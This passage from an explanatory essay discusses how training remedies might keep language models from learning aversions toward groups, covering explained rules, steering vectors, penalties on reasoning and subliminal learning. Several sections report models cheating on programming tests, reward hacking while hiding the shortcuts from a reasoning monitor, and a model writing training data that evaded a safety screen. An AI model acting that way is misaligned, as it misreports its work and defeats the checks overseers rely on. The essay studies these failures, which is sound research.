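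In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The earlier version was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. It gives an example of how a narrow rule might generalize badly. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this was not in the person's interest, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person.

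A rule about politics could similarly turn into an aversion to a group. A model that is required to refuse to discuss a banned movement, without being told why, might learn that the movement's members are dangerous or undeserving. Explaining the rule could prevent this, but an explanation that described the members as a threat to society could make the problem worse, because it would itself teach the aversion.

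The constitution explains Anthropic's reasoning but contains no experiment that tests it. Related experiments suggest that context affects what a model learns. Betley and colleagues prevented broad misalignment by giving the insecure code a harmless purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that telling a model during training that it was acceptable to cheat on programming tests made the cheating much less likely to lead to other misbehavior. The model still cheated, so an explanation can limit how far a behavior spreads without removing it. No known experiment has tested whether teaching reasons prevents an aversion to a group.

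### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent unwanted traits by steering models toward them during training. The idea resembles a vaccine. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a data set contains hostile text about a group and that a model would predict it best with a "disgusted" activity of 3 at the group's name. Ordinary training would change the parameters until they produced that activity:

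0 before training → 3 after training

If the developers add 3 units of the vector throughout training, the model already has the activity needed to fit the data, so training does not adjust its parameters to produce it. When the developers stop adding the vector after training, the activity at the name returns to about 0. The model can still learn other things from the data, such as facts and grammar.

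This method limited the growth of all three traits that Chen and colleagues studied. It also preserved more of the models' general ability than training normally and then subtracting the vector whenever the model runs. Subtraction reduced the traits too, but strong steering lowered the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge.

The method might be harder to apply to a group, because the developers would want to add the vector only where the text mentions the group and would need to know beforehand which groups were at risk. They could also add too much. If fitting the data takes 3 units and the developers add 5, the model could learn to produce −2 to compensate. After training, it might respond too little to real cruelty involving the group. Comparing the model's responses to cruel and harmless acts, as in the earlier example, would help detect this side effect.

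The remedies differ greatly in how close the evidence comes to aversion toward a group:

| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Tested on aversion to a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples and swapped data | Toxicity filters, pronouns | Only as bias in a single task |
| Retraining against political bias | Qwen3-Coder | Partly, through gaps in code security |
| Teaching reasons | Insecure code, cheating on tests | No |
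| Steering during training | "Evil", sycophancy, invented facts | No |

### Penalizing what a model writes

Penalizing hostile statements about a group in a model's written reasoning could hide the aversion instead of removing it, judging by Google's experience with reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to get a high score. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's reasoning.

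According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them increased from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% describes the model's choice of words, so the number of shortcuts it admitted may have fallen much less. Suppose that it took 100 shortcuts at the start, of which it left 11 unmentioned, and that the total rose by 26%, in line with the signs of hacking. It would then take 126 by the end and leave 46 of them unmentioned:

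126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

The number of openly mentioned shortcuts would fall only from 89 to 80, while the number of unmentioned ones would roughly quadruple. In a comparable run where the scoring did not have access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned.

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote that Falun Gong was a sensitive group before it refused to write code. Penalizing such sentences might produce a model that refused just as often but left auditors without one of the few clues they have about the cause. It would be safer to train only on better final answers, although this can also affect the reasoning indirectly.

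### Harmful traits in harmless-looking data

Developers often train one model on text written by another, after filtering out anything objectionable. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found that a trait can pass to the second model despite this filtering, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these numbers alone. The second copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Harmful tendencies could also pass between models in this way.

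A preference for owls is harmless and easy to measure, and nobody has shown that an aversion to a group can spread through numbers as that preference does. If it can, deleting every training example that mentions the group would not stop it. A company could then train a new model on mathematics written by an older model, with no mention of Tibetans, and still pass on the older model's aversion to them.

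Subliminal learning generally appeared only when the two models started from the same base model or a very similar one. It therefore probably does not explain the strong bias CrowdStrike found in a version of Llama trained on R1's answers, because Llama and R1 have different base models. If that bias came from R1, it probably came from the visible content of the answers. Developers can reduce the risk of subliminal learning by generating data with a model from a different family, but they would then need to check for that model's own biases.

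Screening can also fail when the harmful signal is in the text itself. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that an AI model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned. The researchers had told the model to do this and let it practice against the screen, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would happen by accident. But it shows that a data set can be harmful as a whole even if each example passes inspection.

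Developers therefore need to test the trained model as well as its data. They should also withhold some audit tasks from training and from the people who design the remedies. A model trained on matched pairs about payroll programs for Tibetan clinics may learn only to write secure payroll programs for Tibetan clinics. If the gap also closes on tasks and groups not covered in training, developers have better evidence that they have removed a general response to a group's name.
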